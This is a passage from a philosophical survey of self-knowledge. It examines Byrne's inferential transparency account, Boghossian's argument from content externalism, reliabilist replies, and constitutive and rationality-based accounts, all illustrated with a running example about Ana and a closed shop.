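The guarantee depends on the assumption, which Roche brings out, that anyone who concludes or judges that p thereby believes that p. Christopher Peacocke describes an administrator who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. If she uses the schema, she will wrongly ascribe the belief to herself.

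Aaron Zimmerman, by contrast, finds it "unassailable" that judging involves believing at that moment. He suggests that the administrator gains the belief when she makes the judgement and loses it when her attention moves on. This preserves the guarantee by making some beliefs very short-lived. But if Ana's belief that the shop is closed lasted only while she was thinking about it, it wouldn't be the standing state that keeps her at home, which is presumably what Ben wanted to know about.

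Roche, who is inclined to agree with Peacocke, therefore tries to defend the schema without the guarantee. He argues that people who already believe something tend to judge that it is true when they consider it, and people who don't believe it tend not to. Ana's judgement is then a good sign of what she believed when Ben asked, even if a person can judge without believing or believe without judging. On this version her method is reliable but not certain to be right, and privileged access requires only reliability.

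### A step that looks unreasonable

Matthew Boyle thinks that no sensible person could make Byrne's inference. In *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011), he argues that the inferential approach faces a "basic difficulty", and in a passage that Barnett quotes he calls the step "mad". Ana can ask herself what shows that she believes the shop is closed. "The shop is closed" does not answer her question, because even if it is true, it "has no tendency to show that I believe it". Boyle holds that a thinker who makes an inference must see, or seem to see, how the premise supports the conclusion, and that it is not enough for one thought to trigger another.

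Barnett also rejects Byrne's inference, but he doesn't think this objection defeats it. A student who has absorbed a bad theory of knowledge may deny that she has any good reason to believe she has hands, yet her belief is still justified. Any rule that people must be able to endorse their inferences on reflection therefore has to be about what they would endorse if they weren't misled by bad theories. Byrne can say that Ana would endorse the step if she gave up the theory that a good reason must always be evidence.

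In *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, Byrne (2025) also disputes Boyle's view of inference. He discusses someone who reasons from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" without having the concept of one thing following from another. Boyle holds that she must have some implicit insight into the connection, which she could make explicit if she had the right concepts. Byrne replies that the potential to become aware of something isn't already a hidden kind of awareness, any more than an acorn is a hidden kind of tree.

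These replies show that Ana needn't find her inference mad. But suppose she reflects on it and works out, by the four steps above, that it can't lead her to a false conclusion. She will have discovered that her *concluding* that the shop is closed guarantees that she believes it, but not that the shop's being closed guarantees this. The step looks sensible to her because of a fact about her own mind, and Byrne's premise was supposed to be about the shop alone.

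### Reasoning from a supposition

Ordinary inferences also work when people only suppose that the premise is true. Ana can think "suppose the shop is closed; then the owner will be at home", whether or not she believes that it is closed. Valaris, in *Transparency as Inference*, objects that Byrne's schema can't be used in this way. His example concerns creationism, but the shop will do. Suppose that next Monday Ana has no idea whether the shop is closed and reasons like this:

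1. Suppose that the shop is closed.
2. Then I believe that the shop is closed.
3. But I don't believe that the shop is closed.
4. So the shop isn't closed.

If this argument worked, Ana would have proved from her own ignorance that the shop is open. The mistake is in step 2, which applies Byrne's schema to a supposition. Inductive reasoning also works under suppositions, so the schema's falling short of deductive proof doesn't explain the mistake. For example, a hiker who thinks "we might get lost, so we should pack more water" has reasoned from the supposition that they get lost to what they would then need.

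Valaris explains the difference by what an inference is based on. When Ana infers that the owner is at home, her ground is that the shop is closed, not that she believes it is. She should therefore be able to see what follows from the shop's being closed even if she only supposes that it is. If "I believe that the shop is closed" doesn't follow under that supposition, then the shop's being closed isn't her ground for thinking that she believes it.

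Byrne has compared his schema to an accepted rule of logic that seems to have the same limitation. In some logical systems, a person who has proved a statement can write "necessarily" in front of it, though she can't do this to a statement she has merely assumed. Valaris answers that the real premise of this rule is that the statement is a theorem, which means it can be proved without assumptions. If one supposes that a statement is a theorem, it does follow that the statement is necessary. This answer seems right, and it leaves Byrne without an accepted rule that shares his schema's limitation.

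A defender could say instead that we should expect the failure, since the schema works because the thinker believes the premise, and under a supposition she may not believe it. But then Ana's belief explains why the schema works, which is Valaris's point.

Barnett describes a possible fallback, in which Ana's mind uses its capacity for reasoning to get from her belief about the shop to her belief about herself, without treating the shop's being closed as a reason. This "redeployment" wouldn't need to obey the rules of good inference, but something else would have to explain why its results are justified. A reliabilist could offer the same explanation that inner sense theorists give for their scanners.

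### Evidence and degrees of confidence

Barnett's own objection is that one statement is a good reason to believe another only if the first is strong evidence for the second. A low barometer reading is a good reason to expect low pressure because such readings usually occur when pressure is low. The fact that it will rain is weak evidence that a particular person believes it will, unless she is so expert that she rarely fails to predict it. Similarly, shops often close without Ana knowing, so the fact that a shop has closed is weak evidence that she believes it has.

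Byrne can reply that we should judge an inference by whether the process of inferring is reliable, not by whether facts of one kind correlate with facts of the other. These two standards usually give the same result. For example, reasoning from a barometer to the pressure is reliable only if the barometer works. They give different results for Byrne's schema, because the process is reliable even though the shop's opening hours and Ana's beliefs are only loosely connected. Barnett grants that someone who judges inferences by the reliability of the process has a principled reason to accept the schema, but he thinks this is a reason to reject that way of judging them.

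He has a stronger case where the schema works differently from other inferences, and he doesn't rely on Gallois's weaker complaint that the schema fits no standard pattern of good reasoning. Many philosophers think that people can justifiably believe what others tell them without independent argument that the speakers are truthful, and that doesn't fit the standard patterns either.

Suppose that on Sunday morning Ana concludes that the shop is closed. From this she infers that Ben will come home without bread and, by the schema, that she believes on Sunday morning that the shop is closed. At noon she sees customers coming out. She gives up her conclusion about the bread because she no longer accepts its premise, but she keeps the conclusion that on Sunday morning she believed the shop was closed. Barnett, whose own example involves rain and a tennis match, takes this to show that the self-ascription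 doesn't continue to depend on the premise the way an ordinary conclusion does.

Confidence also works differently in the schema than in ordinary inference. If Ana becomes surer that the shop is closed, she should become surer that Ben will have no bread. But if she is only 60% confident that it is closed, it would be odd for her to be 60% confident that she *believes* it is closed, since she may be certain that she is unsure. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* adds that a conclusion ordinarily inherits any weakness in the justification of its premise, whereas the schema is supposed to justify self-ascriptions however badly supported the premise is.

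Byrne might say that in the 60% case Ana starts from a different premise, "the shop is probably closed", and infers that she believes it is probably closed. That is plausible, but believing that something is probable may not be the same as being fairly confident of it, and a small child could be fairly confident without having the idea of probability. Goldman's objection that Nichols and Stich's copying device leaves out how strongly a belief is held also applies here.

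These differences also weaken one of the account's main attractions. Byrne calls it *economical* because it explains self-knowledge with capacities that people need anyway, while inner sense theories add a special mechanism. Barnett points out that the reasoning system would have to suspend its usual handling of suppositions, confidence and changes of mind whenever it produced a self-ascription. A system with that many exceptions may not be much simpler than a Monitoring Mechanism.

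### Revealing a belief or creating one

Suppose Ben phones to ask whether Ana thinks the shop is closed, and she has never thought about it. She looks out of the window, sees the shutters down and says "yes, I think it's closed". Her answer is true, but she didn't yet believe the shop was closed when Ben asked. Nishi Shah and David Velleman observe that a person who wants to know whether she *already* believes something shouldn't start a new investigation into whether it is true.

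Gertler compares the method with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. Anyone who follows this rule will end up with a true belief but won't learn what their toes were doing before they tried.

Byrne replies that he never meant people to investigate the question again. He recalls that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and concludes that he believes it, without reviewing the evidence. Likewise, when Ana recalls that the shop closes on Sundays, she retrieves a belief she already has.

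Roche makes the restriction more exact by saying that his two tendencies hold only if the person uses no new information, and makes no new use of stored information, while she considers the question. The second condition is needed because Ana might remember that it is Sunday and that the shop closes on Sundays, but connect the two facts only when Ben asks.

Gertler thinks that such a restriction gives up the idea of looking outward. Ana usually looks out of the window when she wants to find out whether the shop is closed. If she has to rely on what is already in her mind and keep it separate from anything new, she is in one sense looking inward, even though she is thinking about the shop. Gertler compares her to a diner who is asked whom she can see in the mirror. The person reflected is sitting behind her, but she mustn't turn round to look.

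This seems a good objection to Evans's claim that one uses *whatever* procedure one has for settling the question about the world, but it is less damaging to Byrne. Ana can keep away from the window without having an opinion about her own beliefs, just as the diner can keep facing forward without thinking about mirrors. Her premise is still about the shop, even though the restriction limits how she arrives at it.

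Sometimes, however, the method misses a belief even when the person uses no new information. Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows that this is a superstition, but whenever he spills some, he feels dread and throws a pinch over his shoulder. If he considers whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will say no and conclude that he believes it is harmless. If he instead pictures the salt falling and notices his dread, he may realise that part of him still believes the superstition. Like Cora with her prejudice, he learns more about himself from his reactions than from considering the evidence.

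One reply, which Gertler credits to Byrne, is that Nick has both beliefs, so the method correctly reveals one of them. She accepts this, but the other belief, which governs what Nick does with the salt, also needs explaining.

Her second example is Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When asked what she thinks the future holds, Lucy considers his financial prospects, remembers that he cares about nothing but the piano, and answers that they will probably never marry. She chose a reason that was easy to put into words, and dwelling on it may change her mind. Roche's second condition would exclude this case if Lucy had never before used Schroeder's finances as a reason to doubt the marriage. But it isn't clear that Lucy could tell, while answering, that she was breaking the condition.

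Byrne's guarantee doesn't cover these failures. It ensures that when Ana completes the inference, she has the belief she ascribes to herself, but not that she will find every belief she has. The schema also doesn't explain how Ana knows that she has *no* opinion. If she considers the shop and can't tell whether it is closed, she has no premise for the inference, yet she can readily tell Ben that she doesn't know what to think.

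### Desires and intentions

Baker, in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, notes that the transparency method looks most plausible for belief, since a person's beliefs are her picture of the world. It is harder to see which fact about the world Ana could use to infer what she wants or intends.

Byrne argues that a single method, requiring only ordinary reasoning, gives people knowledge of every kind of mental state they have. If people had separate mechanisms for knowing their beliefs and their desires, an injury or disorder ought sometimes to damage only one of them. Some people would then know what they believed in the normal way but have to work out what they wanted from their own behaviour. Byrne says that such people don't seem to exist, and he thinks the same is true of people who are otherwise rational but self-blind. His argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for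 exceptions, and Nichols and Stich already claim to have found people whose knowledge of their own minds is selectively impaired.

For desire, Byrne tentatively suggests the inference "going to the concert is desirable, so I want to go". This inference isn't self-verifying, because someone can think an outing desirable without wanting to go on it. Katherine might decide that having a second child would be desirable and still not know whether she wants one.

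Knowledge of one's intentions is even harder to explain this way. Byrne first considers the inference "doing this is the best option, so I intend to do it". But a person may be too listless to do what she thinks best, or may have no best option. Someone mixing vodka and orange juice can know that she intends to pour the vodka first, though she thinks either order equally good.

His own proposal starts from the future:

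> I will do it.
>
> So, I intend to do it.

People often express a decision by saying what they will do. When Ana decides to bake bread, she might say "I'll bake some". But people also expect to do things that they don't intend. A runner may know that she will wear down her trainers in a marathon, and a lazy student may know that he will fail an exam.

Byrne's solution is that people don't conclude that they intend to do something if they think their belief that they will do it rests on good evidence. The runner expects to wear down her trainers because she knows that marathons wear down shoes, so she doesn't conclude that she intends to. Ana believes she will bake because she has decided to, not because of evidence about her habits.

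To apply this test, Ana has to know something about why she believes that she will bake, which is a fact about her mind. Byrne accepts this, but argues that the belief schema has already explained how she knows what her evidence is. If she takes something to be evidence, she believes it, and she can find out what she believes. But the belief schema explains only how she knows what she believes, and knowing *which* of her beliefs supports another seems to require more than that.

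Boyle sees a more basic problem. In his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, he distinguishes saying "I will" as a decision from saying it as a prediction, and argues that Ana can move from "I will" to "I intend to" only because she already understands her thought as a decision. Byrne answers that a decision affects her thinking in special ways, such as leading her to check whether she has flour, but that her thought can have these effects without her being aware, even implicitly, that it came from a decision.

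If Byrne is right about that, the schema for intention remains possible but is less secure than the one for belief. He calls the intention schema "practically" self-verifying, meaning that people who use it carefully will mostly be right.

### If the inference falls short of knowledge

A rule can guarantee true beliefs without yielding knowledge. Suppose someone follows the rule "if it is raining, believe that 17 × 19 = 323". Following the rule can never give her a false belief, because 17 × 19 is 323. But if the rain is her only basis for the belief, she doesn't know that 17 × 19 = 323.

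Byrne claims only that beliefs formed by his schema are typically *safe*, meaning that they couldn't easily have been false, not that self-verification is enough. Safety helps him answer the objection that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. Suppose a person reads a broken barometer that she takes to be working, concludes that the pressure is low, and happens to be right. Philosophers often say she lacks knowledge because her reasoning depends on a falsehood. Byrne prefers to say she lacks it because she could easily have been wrong. Ana, by contrast, couldn't easily have been wrong about what she believed, even on the Sunday when the shop was open. The same holds for a person who believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger only because a fortune-teller told him so. He knows that he believes it, even though his premise is baseless.

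Safety isn't sufficient for knowledge either, as Byrne admits and as the rule about rain suggests. But he argues that if the schema describes how people ordinarily form beliefs about their own beliefs, we should assume that it gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* objects that privileged access is defined in terms of knowledge, so a theory can't explain privileged access without explaining why the method yields knowledge.

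Gallois tried to justify the inference another way, by arguing that anyone who never made it would be deeply irrational. According to Gallois, if a man gave up creationism overnight and had never ascribed the belief to himself, he could remember the previous day only as one on which life *was* six thousand years old. Byrne replies that the man would lose his old belief and not notice that he had changed his mind. Even if a rational thinker must make the inference, it might not give her knowledge.

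A reliabilist can say more for the schema than Byrne does. The rule about rain produces the same sum whatever its follower thinks, whereas Ana's conclusion varies with her belief. If she had thought the shop was open, she would have concluded that she believed it was open. A process that is almost always right, and that follows the facts in this way, is about as good a source of knowledge as reliabilists require. Internalists will reply that Ana still has no reason for her conclusion, since the fact that the shop is closed doesn't show what she believes.

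If the internalists are right, the schema can still explain why Ana's statements about her beliefs are nearly always *true*, and why Ben can't get the same accuracy by the same method. This advantage in accuracy would justify Ben in taking her word for what she believes, but it wouldn't be privileged access in Byrne's sense unless something else turned her true beliefs about what she believes into knowledge.

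All this assumes that people actually make the inference, which Roche treats as a separate, psychological question. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, agrees that the transparency method yields inferential knowledge, but Richard Moran, who also defends the method, denies that it involves inference. Evans's observation doesn't settle whether people make the inference, because Ana would think about the shop both if she were using Byrne's schema and if, as Peacocke holds, her judgement that the shop is closed were itself her reason for saying that she believes it.

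## Arguments that no causal or inferential route can explain it

Evans's observation leaves open how Ana gets from a fact about the shop to a fact about her own mind. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it is hard to see how anyone could get there by any route. He considers three ways in which a person might know what she is thinking:

1. She infers it from other things that she believes.
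2. She observes it, by some kind of inward look.
3. She knows it on the basis of nothing, or at least of nothing empirical.

He finds serious objections to all three, but he thinks nobody can seriously accept that people are ignorant of their own minds. He treats the result as a paradox and admits that he can't see the way out.

### The objection to inference

Boghossian's example of the thought about lousy composers counts against the view that we infer our thoughts from our behaviour. His more general argument depends on internalism. He imagines Sam, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no good reason to think so. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, although news reports place him in Washington. The reports are a hoax and Sam is right, but from his own standpoint the belief is irrational. Internalists take such cases to show that a person who bases one belief on another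 must know that she holds the other and grasp how it supports the first.

On an internalist view, if Ana infers "I believe that the shop is closed" from some premise, she must already know that she believes the premise. If she knows that by inference too, she must know that she believes a further premise, and so on without end. An internalist therefore has to accept that people know some of their mental states without inference.

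This regress starts whatever the premise is about, unlike the one that threatened Cassam. Byrne's premise is a fact about the shop, but Ana would still have to know that she believes it, which is what his schema was supposed to tell her. Byrne can reject this requirement, as any reliabilist would. Even an internalist could require only that Ana accept the premise and see what it supports, not that she know she accepts it. The argument therefore rules out inference only if justification requires her to know that she believes the premise.

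### Water and twater

His objection to observation starts from what determines what a thought is about. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Suppose a woman just like Ana lives there and also says "water is wet". Putnam argued that two such women are thinking different things. Ana got her concept from H₂O, so she is thinking about water. Her twin has never come across any water, so she is thinking about XYZ, which philosophers call "twater".

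Tyler Burge argued that a thinker's concepts also depend partly on her community. Suppose that Ana has the concept of arthritis, and that a duplicate of her grew up among people who use the word "arthritis" for all rheumatoid ailments. According to Burge, the duplicate has a different concept, even though she and Ana are internally the same. *Content externalism* is the general view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history.

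One argument from this view to scepticism is that Ana can't tell by looking inward whether the local lakes contain H₂O or XYZ, so she can't tell whether she is thinking about water or twater. Boghossian considers this argument too quick. A man can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand, even if he couldn't distinguish it from every possible counterfeit. He only has to rule out *relevant* alternatives. Counterfeits aren't relevant if there are none around, and for most people twater isn't relevant either.

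In the *slow-switching* case, somebody has been moving Ana back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth without her knowledge. Each time, she stays long enough to acquire the local concepts and lose the old ones, but everything seems the same to her. She is now on Twin Earth and has a thought that she would express as "water is wet". Most externalists would say that this thought is about twater. But because of her travels, the possibility that she is thinking about water is now relevant, just as counterfeits are relevant in a town full of them, even for a visitor who has never heard of them. To rule it out, Ana would need evidence about her surroundings that she doesn't have. Boghossian concludes that it is hard to see how she could know what she is thinking, let alone know it directly.

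Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, warns against relying on the reply that nobody really travels like this. People may sometimes be in relevantly similar circumstances without realising it, and Peter Ludlow has argued that this does happen.

The case weakens the comparative claim less. Ana doesn't know which of two liquids her thought is about, but if Ben has been making the same journeys, he doesn't know either. Whoever has been moving her may know her thoughts better than she does, but she could keep her advantage over everyone else.

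### Thoughts without labels

Boghossian thinks the problem would remain even if content externalism were false. On a common view, a thought is about water and not gin because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Gin is a relevant alternative for anyone, even without a second planet. Following Hume, he holds that nobody can discover what a thing tends to cause just by inspecting it; one has to see how it behaves over time.

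According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge and John Heil deny that recognising a state requires identifying the relations that make it the state it is. Boghossian accepts the general point, since a person can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged. His own principle is the narrower one that mere inspection reveals only a thing's intrinsic properties, which it has regardless of its relations to other things.

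The value of a dime is only an apparent counterexample. It depends on economic and social arrangements, and people can see it at a glance only because the coin has "ten cents" stamped on it. If all coins looked exactly alike, and each was worth five or ten cents depending on which mint had made it, nobody could tell a coin's value by looking. Boghossian holds that thoughts are like these identical coins, with nothing intrinsic to them that corresponds to their content. Even if thoughts did carry a stamp, working out their content from it would be an inference.

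This seems right about inspection, but an inner sense doesn't have to inspect anything. Nichols and Stich's mechanism copies the thought, including its content. Boghossian's objection is therefore stronger against an inner sense that recognises thoughts by how they appear than against causal routes in general. David Pitt starts from the same premises but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that people do know their thoughts by introspective observation, and that this is a reason to doubt that content is a matter of relations.

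### A judgement that contains its subject

In 1988 Burge proposed a way of knowing one's thoughts that involves no inspection. Suppose Ana judges "I am thinking that water is wet". She can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgement. The judgement is therefore true whenever she makes it.

Moving her to Twin Earth makes no difference. Once her concepts have changed, the words "water is wet" express a thought about twater, both by themselves and as part of the longer judgement. So she can't judge that she is thinking about water while thinking only about twater.

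Boghossian agrees that such judgements verify themselves, but he thinks they are only a small part of self-knowledge. Ana can judge "I believe that water is wet" without believing it, or "I fear that water is wet" without fearing it. Only judgements about merely thinking something verify themselves, and only if the thought and the judgement are simultaneous. If Ana thinks that water is wet and a moment later judges "I just now thought that water is wet", the earlier thought isn't part of the judgement, and she could be wrong. Yet Boghossian considers cases of this kind, in which a thought occurs to us and we then know what it was, central to self-knowledge.

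Burge's reply could therefore explain how Ana knows that she is *thinking of* the shop as closed, but not how she knows that she believes it is closed, which is what Ben asked.

A judgement that is guaranteed to be true may also fall short of knowledge. A hiker who is completely lost can truly say "I am here", but this won't help anyone find her. Ana's judgement about her thought is likewise true on either planet. If someone asks her, back on Earth, whether she has recently thought about a different liquid that resembles water, she will wrongly say no. She doesn't seem to have forgotten anything, and Boghossian asks whether she is wrong because she never knew those thoughts. A defender of Burge can answer that she knew them at the time, but lost the ability to remember them as thoughts about twater when she lost the concept of twater.

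### The reliabilist reply

Michaelian examines the reply that introspection can rule this alternative out, even if we accept the whole story of Ana's travels, including the alternative's relevance. Its main premise is that when a person introspects, a passing thought reliably causes her to believe that she is having a thought with that content.

Suppose that Ana is back on Earth, thinks that water is wet, and believes that she is thinking so. If she had been thinking that twater was wet, that thought would have caused her to believe that she was thinking about twater. Her belief about what she is thinking therefore changes when her thought does, even though she doesn't know that she has moved between planets. She seems to meet the conditions of two versions of reliabilism. On one, she knows what she is thinking because she would believe it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. On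 the other, *process reliabilism*, her belief is justified because it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs.

So far this shows only that slow switching doesn't disprove privileged access. Michaelian goes further, arguing that if passing thoughts reliably cause true beliefs about their contents, then reliabilism implies that the beliefs people form about those contents through properly working introspection are justified. He calls this a modest form of privileged access. It isn't privileged access in Byrne's sense, because it doesn't rule out another method being just as good.

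Gertler objects that even with a wire from Ana's brain to Ben's, Ana would keep an advantage, because her belief about her thought contains that thought, as Burge says, while Ben's belief about it can't.

Michaelian replies by altering the case. Suppose Ana's own introspection is disabled, and the device now causes her beliefs about her thoughts in exactly the way it causes Ben's. If her thought is part of her belief, it is hard to see why it isn't also part of his. Gertler could say that it is part of neither. But then, in a world where everyone had such a device in the skull instead of the natural mechanism, nobody's beliefs would contain their thoughts, although everything else about their self-knowledge would be the same. Michaelian says that this would turn introspection into "a sort of magic".

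His reply seems effective against the idea that containment depends on a special kind of cause. But Burge's version has an asymmetry that no causal connection removes. When Ben judges "Ana is thinking that water is wet", he too has to think that water is wet, but his thinking it doesn't make his judgement true, because the judgement is about Ana. The thinker of the contained thought is also the person the judgement is about only in the first person. Byrne's schema works for a similar reason.

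Process reliabilists also face the *generality problem*, which is how to decide which type of process produced a belief. When Ana reports a passing thought, she is introspecting, but she may also be introspecting while tired or on a Sunday, and these types may differ in reliability. Psychologists have found many errors in what people report about their own minds. If the same type of process produced those errors and Ana's report, her belief may not be justified. Michaelian adopts Alston's suggestion that we identify a process by the psychological mechanism that carries it out. He argues that current theories of how people understand minds then give reason to count introspection as reliable. His conclusion therefore depends on what psychologists find out about the mechanism.

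It also depends on reliabilism. To an internalist, Ana may look like Sam, who was right about the President but had no reason to think so. Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. In a doctoral thesis, Stubbs (2021) is unconvinced by the most prominent arguments that externalism rules out self-knowledge. But Boghossian continued to think that nobody had satisfactorily explained how people could know their own minds if externalism was true, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*.

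### Knowing on the basis of nothing

To show how something could be known on the basis of nothing, Boghossian gives examples of judgements that need no evidence. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it. According to some philosophers, there may be no fact about whether a person is jealous until she judges that she is, and her judgement then makes it so. Boghossian calls such knowledge "cognitively insubstantial" because having it isn't an achievement.

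He doubts that self-knowledge is like this. People can learn more about their thoughts by attending to them. Some adults describe their inner states better than others do, and most adults do it better than children. Most importantly, people make mistakes about their minds and fail to notice things in them. The only convincing explanation he knows for such failures is that the person was badly placed to get the relevant evidence, which cannot happen if no evidence is needed.

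### Can a rational person be self-blind?

Sydney Shoemaker tried to show that rational thinkers need no detector for their own beliefs. He imagined a condition that he called *self-blindness*. A colour-blind person can learn from a book that a flower is red. A self-blind person could similarly learn what he believes, but only as other people do, for example by observing what he does. He would have the concept of belief and would be as intelligent and rational as anyone else. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, sets out the argument like this:

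1. If people's mental states were wholly distinct from their beliefs about them, self-blindness would be possible.
2. Self-blindness is not possible.
3. Therefore people's mental states are not wholly distinct from their beliefs about them.

To support the second step, Shoemaker asks us to try to imagine a self-blind man, George. George might have good evidence that it is raining while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. We would then expect him to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". G. E. Moore made remarks of this kind famous, and Silins's argument about judgements relies on one. Because George is rational, he will see that the remark is absurd and won't make it.

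George also understands what belief is, so he will see that he ought to answer yes to "Do you believe that it's raining?" just when he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" He will say "I believe the keys are in my office" when he has only a hunch about where they are. Since nothing in his behaviour would distinguish him from other people, Shoemaker concludes that we haven't succeeded in imagining a self-blind man.

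According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shoemaker adds that a self-blind person couldn't tell others what he believed, which would prevent him from cooperating with them. He would also be a stranger to himself, and might notice that he was taking aspirin without realizing that he was in pain.

The argument about George may seem to assume that acting like someone with self-knowledge is the same as having it. Parrott replies on Shoemaker's behalf that George's rationality will lead him from what he takes to be true to the right self-ascriptions. But then George answers a question about his beliefs by considering the weather, which is the transparency method. If this method gives him knowledge, he isn't self-blind, but Byrne can agree, since he thinks everyone uses it. If it doesn't, George might be self-blind and still behave like everyone else.

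### The constitutive account

Shoemaker concludes that certain mental states and beliefs about them are connected by their nature, a view called a *constitutive account*. On this account, if Ana believes that the shop is closed, is rational and has the concept of belief, nothing more has to happen for her to believe that she believes it, so no scanner has to detect the first belief and produce the second. According to Shoemaker, this is because whatever plays the causal role of the first belief in a rational creature also does enough for the creature to count as having the second.

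Matthew Boyle thinks that believing something and believing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state. Annalisa Coliva instead thinks that taking oneself to believe something can make it true that one believes it.

Shoemaker's view would explain why Ana is better placed than Ben to know her own mind. Ben's belief about her mind is separate from her mind, so something has to cause it, and that cause can mislead him. On Shoemaker's view, Ana's belief about her own mind is not separate from it in this way.

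According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amy Kind replies that the impossibility of self-blindness wouldn't show *how* people know their own minds, because all rational creatures might have an inner sense. Similarly, fish must get oxygen to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that they get it without gills.

Shoemaker could answer that an inner sense might break, leaving a person rational but self-blind. A defender of inner sense would then have to say that the breakdown would damage the person's rationality too. This is somewhat plausible, because someone who couldn't detect his own beliefs might be unable to notice and correct conflicts among them. Shoemaker himself says that a rational being has to be sensitive to the contents of its beliefs and desires to revise them.

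In a related reply, Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but rejects the first step of the argument. Shoemaker compares beliefs with trees and mountains, which could exist without anyone able to perceive them. Parrott objects that a tree is a thing, while a belief is a property of a thinker, and properties can be independent of each other even if some things can't have one without the other. Being brown and being an animal are independent, since a table can be brown. But a horse can't be brown without being an animal, because of what horses are and not because of anything about brownness. Similarly, a rational thinker might be unable to have beliefs without access to them because of what rationality is, even if the beliefs and the access are separate.

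Parrott then offers an explanation of this kind. Suppose a man notices that he keeps checking his locks and looking over his shoulder, and infers that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour doesn't show whether he has any reason to think the neighbourhood *is* unsafe, or whether he would still say so if he thought about it. But when a rational person ascribes a belief to herself in the ordinary way, she takes it to depend on her reasons. If she judges that there are no good reasons for it, she should stop believing it at once. Parrott concludes that she must have some access to her beliefs that doesn't rest on her behaviour.

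He concludes that rational people are necessarily disposed to form true beliefs about their own attitudes. Tiredness or distraction can prevent the disposition from operating, which gives him a simple explanation of mistakes. Constitutive theorists need a more complicated explanation. Some restrict their claim to a special class of attitudes, and others say the connection holds only in certain conditions.

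Parrott's account supports peculiar access better than privileged access. He acknowledges that having this capacity doesn't by itself make a person's beliefs about her own attitudes authoritative or privileged. Like Kind's reply, his account is compatible with many mechanisms, including a causal one. *Externalism, Introspection, and Reliable Self-Knowledge* goes further in defending inner sense, arguing that if content externalism is true, the necessary connections that Burge and Shoemaker propose can't exist.

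Timothy Williamson raises another problem for constitutive accounts. Suppose that Ana's confidence that the shop is closed declines gradually as she sees people walk past with bread. Just before it becomes too low to count as belief, she still believes that the shop is closed, and let us grant that she also believes that she believes it. A moment later she feels no different and still ascribes the belief to herself, but wrongly. Her earlier self-ascription could so easily have been false that it wasn't knowledge. Williamson concludes that being in a state never guarantees that one is in a position to know it. Ben would hardly do better at the borderline, though, so the argument threatens this guarantee but not Ana's advantage over him in knowing what she believes.

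### Reason and responsibility

Burge's second argument, from 1996, concerns critical reasoning, his term for examining and correcting one's own beliefs. Suppose that Ana believes both that the shop is closed all day and that she will buy bread there this afternoon. Rationally, she ought to resolve the conflict, but she can't do so critically without relying on judgements about what she believes. Burge concludes that she is entitled to rely on them. If she finds that one of her beliefs is unsupported, she immediately has a reason to give it up, whereas finding the same fault in someone else's belief only gives her a reason to argue with that person.

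This entitlement doesn't come from evidence, and it extends beyond the self-verifying judgements in Burge's earlier argument. It could cover Ana's standing belief about the shop as well as her passing thoughts.

Richard Moran uses a similar argument to defend the transparency method. He argues that people couldn't think rationally without the right to assume that their reasons shape their attitudes, so they must have that right. It entitles Ana to answer Ben's question by considering the reasons for thinking that the shop is closed. She is making up her mind, and what she concludes *is* what she believes, whereas in Byrne's schema she appears to treat the closed shop as evidence about her mind. Lucy O'Brien objects that making up her mind would entitle Ana to her answer only if she recognised that her reasons about the shop were evidence of what she believes. People seem able to say what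 they believe without having thought about deliberation in this way.

Boyle thinks that Ana's conscious belief already includes an awareness of itself, so she needs neither an inference nor a special entitlement. To consider whether the shop is closed, she has to be aware of whether she is treating this as settled or as an open question. This awareness is tacit, and isn't a second belief about the first. When Ben asks what she believes, she reflects and makes it explicit, which would explain why she doesn't seem to discover anything when she answers. But Boyle has to show that treating a question as settled requires any awareness of doing so. A small child can act as if the shop is closed without, apparently, being aware of her attitude to it. Byrne's objection about acorns and trees also applies.

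Stoljar (2026), in *The Introspection Principle*, appeals to rationality without relying on agency. His principle is roughly that if you are in a conscious state, you should believe that you are, other things being equal. In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar compares the capacity to follow this principle to the capacity to avoid obvious contradictions. If Ana believes that the shop is shut whenever it is closed, and that it is closed, she should believe that it is shut. Likewise, if she consciously believes that it is closed, she should believe that she believes it. She needs no further evidence in either case.

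Unlike Shoemaker, Stoljar takes the necessity to be normative, according to the Friction podcast episode *152. Daniel Stoljar*. Someone could violate the principle, but she would be less rational than she should be. Stoljar can therefore allow for mistakes, and he replies to Williamson that conscious states need only be knowable in general, which leaves room for exceptions.

Stoljar also explains Evans's observation. A belief is conscious, in his sense, when one attends to what it is about. By thinking about the shop, Ana makes her belief conscious, and if she is rational she will then believe that she has it. This explains why she looks outward, and it doesn't require her to infer anything from what she finds there. According to Friction, Stoljar accepts that people know their own minds in a *different* way from other people's, but denies that they know them *better*. His theory therefore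 explains peculiar access but rejects privileged access.

### Are people rational enough?

If only a perfectly rational thinker is sure to know her own mind, we still need to explain why ordinary people usually know theirs. Quassim Cassam points out that people are reluctant to criticise their reasons and often fail to guard against bias. They also keep beliefs they know are unsupported. The man with the locks may go on believing that his neighbourhood is unsafe even after he has seen it become safe and says that it is safe.

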